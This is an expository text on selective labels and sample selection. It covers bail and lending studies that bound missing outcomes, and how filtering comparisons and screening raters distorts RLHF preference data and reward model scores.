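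A related outcome that is available for all applicants, such as default on a credit card from another bank, can also set the limits. Suppose that card default and loan default agree for 90% of accepted applicants, and that 40% of rejected applicants defaulted on their cards. If the two outcomes agree equally often among rejected applicants, then between 30% and 50% of them would have defaulted on the loan, and the overall rate is between 20% and 28.4%. This range is much narrower than the worst-case range, but it depends on the agreement rate being the same in both groups.

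### Contraction

Different officials often apply different standards to similar cases, so an applicant rejected by one officer might have received a loan from another. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method called contraction that uses these differences to compare a model with human decision-makers. For bail, it works as follows:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate, and take all the defendants that judge saw.
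2. Rank those the judge released by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left, as a share of all the judge's defendants, equals the release rate at which the model is to be tested.
4. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed court, and divide by the number of defendants the judge saw. This is the model's failure rate.
5. Compare it with the failure rate of a judge who has that same release rate.

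Suppose the most lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 800. To test a model at a release rate of 70%, the analyst removes the 100 released defendants with the highest predicted risk. If 80 of the remaining 700 missed court, the failure rate is 8% of all 1,000 defendants. Another judge who saw 1,000 similar defendants, released 700 and had 100 failures would have a failure rate of 10%, so the model would do better.

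The method avoids the missing outcomes of defendants whom a judge detained because it only adds detentions among those whom a judge released. A detained defendant cannot miss court except in unusual circumstances, so the effect of each extra detention is known.

Contraction requires judges to see similar defendants, which random assignment would ensure. It cannot test a model at a release rate above that of the most lenient judge, and the result will be noisy if that judge heard few cases. It also tests the model together with that judge's detentions, so if the judge was unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, the result will overstate the model's skill.

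### The New York bail study

The best-known application of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which covers 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, and the study uses missed court appearances as its outcome. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date.

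In the working-paper version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) set aside 203,338 cases for a final check. They trained a model on released defendants in 80% of the remaining cases and tested it on the other 20%. The model combined many small decision trees and used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants in the top 1% of the model's predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges might have known the risk and still considered detention too harsh, so these figures did not prove that they had made mistakes. To test that explanation, the researchers compared stricter judges with more lenient ones. They grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, because judges appeared to be assigned almost at random within these groups. They then divided the judges into fifths by leniency.

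The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. If judges had ranked defendants as the model did, all the extra people detained by the next fifth would have come from the riskiest 12.0%. Only 33.2% of them did, and the rest had lower predicted risk. The researchers then used the model to choose additional people to detain from among the defendants whom the most lenient fifth had released.

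| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Second fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra defendants the judges detained | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Resulting fall in missed court dates | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Extra detentions the model needed for the same fall | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |
| Fall if the model made as many extra detentions as the judges | 20.1% | 32.9% |

To check whether the lenient judges' skill explained these results, the researchers trained a model only on defendants whom the most lenient fifth had released. If those judges had been unusually good at using information missing from the data, the model would have underestimated how often defendants released by stricter judges missed court, but its predictions were about right.

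The study's main figures come from a simulation in which the model makes every release decision. Because the model would release some people whom judges had detained, contraction cannot evaluate it. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using those of similar defendants whom judges had released, a form of reject inference. In the published version, the model could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without more missed court dates. A separate analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties also found gains of 18.8% and 24.5%.

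The researchers explain that filling in outcomes could fail if, for example, judges never released young people with gang tattoos and the data did not record the tattoos. The procedure would assume that these people behave like young defendants without tattoos, so a model that released them would look safer than it was. As an extreme test, the researchers assumed that every defendant whom the most lenient fifth of judges would have detained would miss court if released. The model still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates and 44.2% of its reduction in detention, partly because most of the original gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are in the data.

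Judges may also care about things other than missed court dates, so a model that does better on one goal could do worse on others. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, and it is a separate problem from missing labels. They checked several other goals and found that releasing defendants in order of their risk of missing court would also have reduced arrests for violent crimes by 15%. In the published version, they report that the gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. They caution that the argument would not work for sentencing, where judges also weigh considerations such as deterrence and remorse. Their estimates also assume that judges would always follow the model, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

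In later work, the economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether judges' preferences or private information could explain their apparent mistakes. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that a model would outperform judges in general.

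### Learning from several decision-makers

A randomized comparison of two decision-makers can show how many more good applicants one wrongly rejects than the other, which neither one's records can show alone. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 100 applicants to each of two officers. One accepts 58, of whom 7.4 default, and the other accepts 70, of whom 12 default. So the first accepts 50.6 good borrowers and the second accepts 58. Random assignment gives each officer about the same number of good applicants, so the second wrongly rejects about 7.4 fewer of them. The lender can weigh this difference against the second officer's 4.6 additional defaults without knowing how many good applicants either officer rejected.

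The performance of a model that has never made real decisions is harder to determine. With one officer's records, the uncertainty comes only from applicants whom the officer rejected and the model would accept, so the range of possible values is narrow if the two usually agree. With two officers, the analyst can use whichever officer's records show more good borrowers among the model's choices, and whichever show more defaulters. This gives a tighter range than contraction, which compares the model only with the officer who accepts the most applicants.

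Some researchers want to go further and recover the true average for everyone. Arnold and colleagues did this for New York by extending a trend to a release rate of 100%. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out exactly when one such calculation succeeds. Let Z identify the decision-maker. They assume that assignment is random among cases with the same features, that decision-makers differ in how often they accept, and that every kind of case, including its unobservables, has some chance of acceptance. The proposed formula is

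P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) ÷ Cov(D, Z | X)

For two loan officers with equal caseloads, the formula divides the difference in their numbers of defaults by the difference in their numbers of loans. The result is the default rate among the extra applicants whom the more lenient officer accepts. The formula treats those applicants as typical of all applicants.

The proof shows that the formula is correct if and only if the gap between the decision-makers' acceptance rates is uncorrelated with risk across values of the unobserved variables. The table compares the original officer, who makes 58 loans with 7.4 defaults, with two hypothetical colleagues.

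| Colleague's acceptance rates | Loans | Defaults | Estimated default rate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% with steady income, 5% without | 53 | 6.1 | 1.3 ÷ 5 = 26% |
| 90% with steady income, 30% without | 66 | 11.4 | 4 ÷ 8 = 50% |

The first colleague is stricter by 5 percentage points with both groups, so the formula gives the true rate. The other is more lenient only with the riskier group, and the formula gives almost twice the true rate. The lender cannot tell from its records which situation applies, because they do not include income.

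Chen and colleagues give three cases in which the condition holds:

- The record contains everything useful for predicting the outcome.
- The unobservables that affect decisions are independent of those that affect outcomes.
- All decision-makers respond to unobservables in the same additive way, as in the first row of the table.

In the first two cases the labels are missing at random, so ordinary weighting would also work if there is overlap. The formula helps correct for unobserved factors only in the additive case, and the researchers consider such restrictions too strong for many real settings.

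Without the condition, the true average must still lie within every decision-maker's worst-case range. That range is 7.4% to 49.4% for the original officer and 11.4% to 45.4% for the colleague with 66 loans. The analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, which here are both the colleague's. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no method can narrow the resulting range without more information. They then train a model to minimize its worst possible error within that range.

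A test of the approach used 10,459 approved home loan applications with known outcomes. It simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the applications they rejected, and varied how much their decisions depended on an unobserved variable. Inverse propensity weighting did about as well as no correction. The model trained on the range did better, and its advantage grew as the decisions depended more on the unobserved variable. It also did better than the model based on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held, probably because the formula divides one estimated covariance by another, which gives unstable results.

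Decision-makers can differ in accuracy as well as leniency. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which each judge decides 1,000 liability cases, with 600 negligent defendants and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 59% of the defendants liable, including 20 of the careful ones, and another finds 51% liable, including 180 of the careful ones. Many studies that use differences between judges assume that a stricter judge rules against everyone a more lenient judge would, plus some others. That assumption fails here because the judge who finds fewer defendants liable overall finds more of the careful ones liable, and a study that relied on it could reach a false conclusion.

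### Outside knowledge

Sometimes an analyst knows the overall rate from another source. If a credit bureau told the lender that 26% of such applicants default on similar loans, the lender could work out that the 42 rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate of (26 − 7.4) ÷ 42, or 44.3%. Wald had the same kind of information about lost planes. The overall rate gives the average for the rejected group but does not identify which members are risky. It also has to describe the right population. A figure of 20%, taken from a safer group of borrowers, would lower the estimate for rejected applicants to 30%.

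Balachandar and colleagues built this kind of knowledge into a model of medical testing. Each patient has a risk score, r = Xb + U, where X is the patient's recorded features and U is an unobservable. The patient has the disease with probability σ(r), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. A doctor orders a test with probability σ(αr + Xc), where α describes how strongly testing follows risk and c describes other influences, such as unequal access to care.

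Many combinations of these numbers fit the data about equally well, so the researchers add two constraints. The prevalence constraint uses public health statistics to fix the share of the whole population that has the disease. The expertise constraint assumes that some features affect testing only through risk, so the researchers set those features' entries in c to zero. For example, height should affect whether a doctor orders a cancer test only through its effect on cancer risk.

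The researchers prove that fixing one unknown in this way does not, on average, make estimates of the others less precise, and usually makes them more precise. The proof assumes the fixed value is correct. In 200 simulated data sets, both constraints generally brought the estimates closer to the truth, except that the expertise constraint did not improve the estimate of how much the unobservables vary.

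They then applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram during the following ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers used national statistics to set the overall cancer rate at 2%, which implies roughly 1% among untested women. They did not apply the expertise constraint to race, socioeconomic status, genetics or age, which might affect testing for reasons other than cancer risk. The model's risk scores predicted diagnoses, and the testing patterns it inferred matched known public health policies. The prevalence constraint made the results more plausible.

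The expertise constraint is a weaker assumption than the one behind De-Arteaga and colleagues' method, which uses experts' consistent decisions as labels.

### Audit samples

The most direct correction is to collect some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the lender picks 10 of the 42 rejected applicants at random and gives them loans. Each represents 4.2 rejected applicants. On average, 4.43 of the 10 default, which implies 18.6 defaults among the 42. Adding the 7.4 defaults among the applicants the officer approved gives 26, the true rate.

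This is inverse propensity weighting with propensities the lender sets. The lender chooses the 10 by lottery, so neither income nor anything else the officer noticed can affect the choice. Every rejected applicant has a chance of selection, so there is also overlap. The lender does not need to know what the officer saw or to have a second officer.

The estimate is right on average but imprecise in a small sample. With 10 audited loans, it would typically be off from the group's true rate by about 6 percentage points. This error, however, shrinks with more data. If 100,000 people applied and the lender audited 1,000 of the 42,000 it rejected, the estimate would typically be off by less than one point.

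Audits are risky because they involve accepting cases that an expert considered bad. About 44% of the audited loans would default, compared with 13% of the others. A court could hardly use a lottery to release defendants whom a judge considers dangerous. The risk is lower for untested patients, since the audit requires only a test.

An audit can also fail if its sample is not random. If some of the 10 chosen applicants turned down the offer for a better one elsewhere, those who remained might be riskier than the 42 as a whole. A lender that audited only applicants it had nearly accepted would learn little about the rest. Audit results would also go out of date if the economy or the mix of applicants changed, so the lender would need to keep auditing for as long as it used the model.

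## Which comparisons enter preference data

Whether a comparison between two model responses enters preference data depends on the choice of prompt and models, whether raters skip the comparison or disagree about it, and which of their judgments the developer keeps. Outsiders can rarely check these choices. According to Lambert's chapter *Preference Data*, in a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, no open model had been released by 2026 with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public sets come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, whose researchers have documented most of their selection rules.

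### From prompt to data set

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a set of about 40,000 comparisons. They took the prompts from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, so the set reflects what some ChatGPT users asked up to April 2024. They removed prompts and responses that might be unsafe, such as those with illegal content or personal information. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Lambert explains that developers usually prefer to compare responses from the model they are training or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways.

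Three to five raters judged each pair independently. They used a six-step scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. They could also answer that neither response was valid, and a single such answer removed the comparison. The researchers kept the three votes closest together and dropped the comparison if those votes spanned more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three votes and rounded the result. The public release includes comparisons that rounded to zero, but the researchers did not train reward models on them.

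*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports how much similar rules removed from an earlier set. About 10% of comparisons failed the two-point test and 22% of the rest came out at zero, leaving 7,118. Votes of −1, 2 and 3 fail the first test, and votes of −1, −1 and 1 fail the second. But five votes of −2, −2, −2, 3 and 3 would enter the data as a unanimous −2, because the rule discards the two dissenters as outliers. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 before these steps to 0.878 after. The paper treats the final figure as a sign of reliable data, but removing disagreement would raise it even if every discarded vote had been careful and sincere.

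Developers differ in how they treat responses that raters find equal or nearly equal. For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt and OpenAI dropped the ties, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, kept ties in the data and counted each as half a win for both responses. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta asked raters how strongly they preferred the better response and trained only on pairs rated at the top two of four levels. A rule like this removes more data as models improve. Over the 14 weekly batches described in *Llama 2* (2023), the share of pairs that raters found nearly equal rose sharply because newer versions of the model gave responses that were harder to tell apart.

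Other teams require raters to agree. *HPSv3* (2025) models people's preferences among AI-generated images. In most of its data, 9 to 19 raters judged each pair, and it trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement was above 95%. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers several media besides text, removed 15% of its samples because raters could not agree and another 23% because the criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific. Filters can also affect the test data. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, a public dataset with four raters per pair. After it removed long texts, 26% of the remaining votes were ties. It ignored them in both training and testing, so its tests could not measure how a reward model handles ties.

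### Filters that ignore the label

Some of these filters do no harm to the scores a reward model learns. Suppose a rule looks only at the prompt x and the two responses, A and B, and let D be 1 if the comparison stays in the data. Then

P(A preferred | x, A, B, D = 1) = P(A preferred | x, A, B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The rule changes how often each kind of pair appears, but not how often A wins when that kind of pair appears. In the terms used for loans, the labels are missing at random. A Bradley-Terry model that can represent the true scores will therefore approach the correct score differences as the data grow. If a developer drops 90% of the coding prompts at random, the estimates for coding become noisier but not biased.

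This holds only where data exist. If the developer drops every coding prompt, the model has to extrapolate from other topics. The model must also be able to represent the true scores. Suppose raters like long answers to research questions and short answers to greetings, but the model can learn only one effect of length for all prompts. The learned effect will be a compromise that depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer kept.

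### When the people who ask also judge

The argument also assumes that the people who judge a comparison have typical preferences for that kind of comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, examine this by treating each comparison as a small experiment. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the label is the outcome. Each person has a potential label for every comparison they might have seen, and a reward model has to predict those labels from the few that people actually gave. Three assumptions make this possible:

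- **Consistency:** the recorded label is the one the person would give to that comparison.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which comparison a person sees is unrelated to what that person would prefer.
- **Positivity:** every possible comparison has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is unrealistic for text, since most possible responses will never appear in any data set. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that features such as topic, correctness and length capture everything about a text that affects people's preferences, and that every combination of these features has some chance of appearing. Together with the first two assumptions, these make it possible to predict labels for new texts, though weaker conditions may sometimes be enough.

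Unconfoundedness can fail when people write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more questions about niche topics and also like detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor jargon in answers to such questions, even when a patient asks them. Lambert mentions a related worry that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them.

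The researchers first tested what happens when two features usually occur together. They used UltraFeedback, a set of responses that GPT-4 had scored for truthfulness, instruction-following and other qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and built training sets in which the differences between responses on the two features had correlations from 0 to 0.9. As the correlation rose, accuracy on new examples like the training data fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. It fell more, from 64.5% to 57.8%, on examples where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. More data could in principle fix this, because no combination of features was completely absent from the training sets.

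The second experiment concerned confounding. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set has two parts. In one, raters judged the helpfulness of responses to ordinary requests, and in the other, they judged the harmlessness of responses to prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing judgements, such as the harmlessness of responses to ordinary requests. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the rater's goal matched the type of prompt. They trained three kinds of reward model and gave each one the rater's goal as an input. The table shows accuracy on comparisons where the goal and the prompt did not match.

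| Training comparisons where goal and prompt matched | Basic model | Separate output for each goal | Separate outputs, trained to ignore prompt type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% (as in the original data) | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. With no mismatched comparisons in training, the more elaborate models did no better than the basic one. When 10% of comparisons were mismatched, the third model recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost. On matching comparisons, by contrast, the basic model's accuracy rose from 60.9% with random prompts to 64.1% with the original arrangement. A developer who tested only on data collected in the usual way would therefore have thought the confounded data were better. Two important limits of the experiment are that a model, rather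 than people, labeled the mismatched comparisons, and that real data seldom include what a rater was trying to judge.

### Filters that depend on the label

The error is different when a comparison's chance of staying in the data depends on which response won. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that A wins among the retained comparisons are

(r_A − r_B) + log [P(D = 1 | A preferred) ÷ P(D = 1 | B preferred)]

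The Bradley-Terry model treats the whole sum as the difference in scores, so the second term is error that more data will not remove.

Meta filtered the safety data for *Llama 2*, excluding pairs in which a rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. In the remaining data, the safe response wins every comparison with an unsafe one, however often raters preferred the unsafe response. The policy may be reasonable, but the resulting scores no longer measure what raters preferred.

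Filtering by the strength of a preference can have a milder effect. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, and that half of those who prefer A feel strongly, compared with a fifth of those who prefer B. If the developer keeps only strong preferences, 35 of every 100 votes remain for A and 6 for B. A's share rises from 70% to 85%, and the learned difference in scores rises from 0.85 to 1.76. The filter would cause no error if strong feelings were equally common on both sides.

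The effect of dropping ties depends on what the scores should mean. If 40% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and 40% call it a tie, dropping the ties gives a score difference of 0.69, the same as if two thirds of raters had preferred A and there had been no ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as in *WebGPT*, gives 0.41. A developer can also model ties as a separate outcome, as in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024).

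### Requiring a unanimous vote

Dropping split votes is the clearest case of a filter that depends on the label. Suppose each of three raters independently prefers A with probability 0.7, and the developer keeps a comparison only if all three agree. They all choose A with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and all choose B with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. The developer keeps 37% of such comparisons, and A wins 0.343 ÷ 0.37 = 92.7% of them. The log-odds are now

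log(0.7³ ÷ 0.3³) = 3 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.3)

so the filter triples the difference in scores, from 0.85 to 2.54. The same holds at any level of agreement, and with k raters the filter multiplies the difference by k.

| Chance that a rater prefers A | Comparisons kept | A's share of those kept | Score difference before | Score difference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 28% | 77.1% | 0.41 | 1.22 |
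| 0.7 | 37% | 92.7% | 0.85 | 2.54 |
| 0.8 | 52% | 98.5% | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 99.9% | 2.20 | 6.59 |

The filter also changes the mix of comparisons, since it keeps 73% of pairs with 90% agreement but only 25% of evenly contested ones.

Tripling the scores does not change which response ranks higher, but it does change the policy that a developer trains on them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty described earlier:

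π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Multiplying r by three has the same effect as dividing β by three, so the penalty would be a third as strong as the developer intended. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1. With the true scores, the trained policy would choose A over B 70% of the time, matching the raters. With the filtered scores, it would choose A 92.7% of the time.

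The developer could compensate by tripling β if the filter affected every comparison equally, but many data sets have different numbers of raters for different comparisons, or combine filtered and unfiltered data. The filter then increases some score differences more than others, and no single value of β corrects them all. The distortion can be large with many raters. If the 95% threshold in *HPSv3* refers to the share of raters who agree, only unanimous pairs can pass, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. With nine raters who each have a 70% chance of preferring A, about 4% of pairs would pass, and the odds in favor of A would rise from 7:3 to about 2,000:1.

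Taking a majority vote distorts scores less because it keeps every comparison. With three raters and the same 70% chance that each prefers A, A wins 78.4% of majority votes, so the score difference grows by a factor of about 1.5. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) studies a simplified setting where all raters follow the same underlying rule with some random error. It proves that a model trained on majority votes learns the right direction but exaggerates the scale by roughly the square root of the number of raters. A model trained on every individual vote gets both right and learns faster, but this advantage depends on the model describing the raters' behavior correctly. When it does not, majority votes can give more dependable results, which is a reason to use them when raters' errors are hard to model.

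### Mistakes and real disagreement

Suppose 30% of the population always prefers response B, the developer draws three raters at random for each comparison, and a filter keeps only the comparisons where all three agree. The minority supplies 30% of the votes before the filter and 7.3% after it. The figures would be the same if every rater had a 30% chance of choosing B. If the split votes came from carelessness, the filtered data overstate how certain people are, but the response they favor is still the better one. If the split votes came from a stable minority, the filter has removed most of that group's preferences from the data. Votes on a single pair are not enough to tell which is true.

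*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using individual votes, including those on comparisons left out of the public version of HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. In a sample of these pairs, the researchers found that over 75% of disagreements involved matters such as style or an ambiguous prompt. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in a response, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant, played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. These figures rely on the researchers' own reading of each pair, but they suggest that many of the disagreements the filters remove are differences in taste.

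Zhang and colleagues also compared reward models trained on combined labels, such as majority votes, with models trained on every vote. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had opposed the majority, models trained on combined labels gave their preferred response an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for models trained on every vote. The ratio of the log-odds is about 1.9, close to the factor of two that Cheng and colleagues' result suggests for four raters. On HelpSteer2 the difference was much smaller, at 0.75 compared with 0.72. Keeping every vote did not fully solve the problem, because both kinds of model still predicted similar score differences for contested pairs and for pairs on which raters agreed.

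### The case for filtering

Low-quality labels can make reward models less accurate. Wang and colleagues report in the HelpSteer2 paper that reward models trained on HH-RLHF and two other early data sets scored no more than 60% on a set of difficult chat comparisons where guessing would score 50%. A model trained on HelpSteer2 scored over 80%. This difference does not isolate the effect of filtering, since the data sets also differ in their prompts, responses and raters.

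Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a filter in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score both responses in every pair. They kept the pairs with the largest differences in score, trained a new reward model on those, and used it to train a language model. For comparison, they repeated the process with random subsets of the same size. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred each language model's response to the one the original rater had chosen. The table shows the best result from several subset sizes.

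| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences | Share of pairs kept in the fourth column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The filter also helped when the researchers trained a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. To see what the filter removed, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Many of the discarded labels may therefore have been mistakes or close to random.

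In principle, this filter also distorts less than a unanimity rule. If the first reward model had been trained on other data, its scores would depend only on the prompt and the responses, and selecting pairs by the size of the score difference would not bias a correct Bradley-Terry model. But Lin and colleagues scored the same pairs they had trained it on, so each label could influence whether its own pair was kept.

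Their theoretical argument for the filter is weaker than the experiment. They start from the fact that a single label treats a win as certain, even if only 70% of raters would agree. They calculate the resulting error in the training loss and conclude that pairs with large differences reduce it. For one pair, however, the error is (1 − p) × (r_A − r_B), where p is the probability that raters prefer A, and r_A and r_B are the scores. If the scores are correct, this error is zero for a pair that splits raters evenly and largest when p is about 0.78. The errors also tend to cancel over many similar pairs, because B wins some of them. Liu, Shi and Sun show that the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), other things being equal. An evenly split pair therefore carries almost three times as much information as one with 90% agreement, provided its label reflects a real preference.

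The experiment could not show whether filtering harmed people with minority preferences. HH-RLHF has one label per pair, so a small difference in score might mean that the responses were equally good, that the rater made a mistake or that people were divided. GPT-4 was the only judge, and the win rates measure average success on prompts from the same data set, so a model that ignored minority preferences could still have scored well.

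Lin and colleagues also report that filtering improved "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a reward model gives to the response the rater chose. Actual accuracy on the test set stayed about the same, so the reward models had only become more confident. When less than about half of the pairs were kept, the language models generally got worse. The researchers suspect that the reward models had learned an oversimplified version of people's preferences, but checking this would have required several votes on each pair.

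## Who remains in the rater pool

A developer's choice of raters determines whose preferences it records, so it can lose minority preferences before anyone compares two responses. The developer or its vendor recruits candidates, tests them and hires those who pass. Later it may remove raters whose answers look careless or unusual, or send some tasks only to certain people, and some raters may quit. Unlike dropping split votes, which removes disagreement only about particular comparisons, removing a rater discards all of that person's votes.

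### Recruitment and screening

OpenAI described its screening for InstructGPT in unusual detail. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The researchers judged candidates on four criteria:

- agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
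- agreement with the researchers' rankings of model responses
- the quality of the responses they wrote to sensitive prompts
- their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech

The researchers made the final choice subjectively, but they looked for about 75% agreement on the first two criteria and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. They used the fourth because they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups but could not legally hire by demographics. However, the first two criteria favored people who shared the researchers' judgements.

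Nineteen raters, fewer than half of the total, answered a voluntary survey about themselves, so the results describe a self-selected group. Three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

A few people can also supply much of the data. For *WebGPT*, OpenAI gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked their work by hand. It ended up with 56 contractors, but the five most active provided about half of the data, an average of about 10% each, compared with 1% for each of the others. Losing one of those five would therefore change the data about as much as losing ten of the others.

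Developers have published much less about their raters since then. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents for six model families, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Model family | What early documents say about choosing raters | What documents from 2025 say |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Screening tests, including agreement with researchers | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Claude | Chose the most prolific workers and did not filter by agreement | Outside platforms recruit and manage the workers |
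| Meta's Llama | Tests of writing, reading and agreement with guidelines, perhaps only for people who wrote example responses | Vendors supply human data, with no details of selection |
| Google's Gemini | Considered diversity in some projects | Nothing |
| Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing | Nothing |

Anthropic's early approach did not use an agreement test, in the hope of collecting more varied judgements. But it still selected raters by choosing prolific workers, which favors people who have more time for the work or do it faster.

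### How an agreement test changes the pool

Suppose 20% of candidates hold a minority view, and a test of agreement with the researchers passes 90% of the majority but only 30% of the minority. Of every 100 candidates, 72 from the majority and 6 from the minority pass, so the minority's share falls from 20% to 7.7%. If the two groups always prefer different responses to some prompt, the majority's share of the votes rises from 80% to 92.3%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on every vote would learn scores for the two responses that differ by 2.48 instead of 1.39. A second test with the same pass rates would reduce the minority's share to 2.7%.

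An ordinary test can produce pass rates like these. Suppose the two groups disagree about a quarter of all comparisons, the researchers' labels follow the majority view, and each candidate answers in line with their own group's view 83% of the time. Majority candidates then agree with the researchers on 83% of comparisons, and minority candidates on 66.5%. If passing requires matching at least 15 of the researchers' labels on 20 random comparisons, 89% of majority candidates and 29% of minority candidates pass.

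A longer test would exclude even more of the minority, because it measures each person's agreement more precisely. With 100 comparisons and a pass mark of 75, about 99% of the majority but only 4% of the minority would pass, and the minority's share of the pool would fall to about 1%.

Whether this is a problem depends on why the developer wants raters. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have the authority to decide how a model should behave, as representatives of the public.

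Testing raters for agreement with the researchers makes sense if the raters are meant to stand in for them. A developer that wants evidence about medicine should look for medical expertise instead. For evidence about public opinion, it needs a representative sample or people who are good at judging what others think. Raters can represent a population only if the developer chooses them at random or in some other representative way, and disagreement among them then isn't evidence of poor work. InstructGPT's selection criteria seem to mix these roles, since they included both agreement with the researchers and the ability to recognize what other groups find offensive.

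To check whether its screening had selected unusual raters, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test. These raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the older GPT-3, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. This is some evidence against a large effect, but average agreement is not a sensitive test. In the example above, screening removes most of the minority but raises the average agreement between two raters only from about 68% to 70%.

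### Removing raters whose answers look unusual

Developers who pay people by the task also have to deal with spammers, who click through without reading. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three methods that try to detect spammers from their answer patterns, using relatively subjective tasks. Most of the methods were much better at finding simulated spammers who answered at random than those who always gave the same answer. But the real spammers whom researchers could reliably identify tended to repeat one answer, and most of the others answered much like good raters. Spammers were often less random than honest raters, so the methods could remove honest people with minority opinions.

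*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, lists seven papers under the theme "post-hoc filtering as diversity-washing". The phrase would fit a developer that recruits a varied group of raters and then removes those who disagree.

A developer can also check whether each rater's judgements are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect a settled preference. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100.

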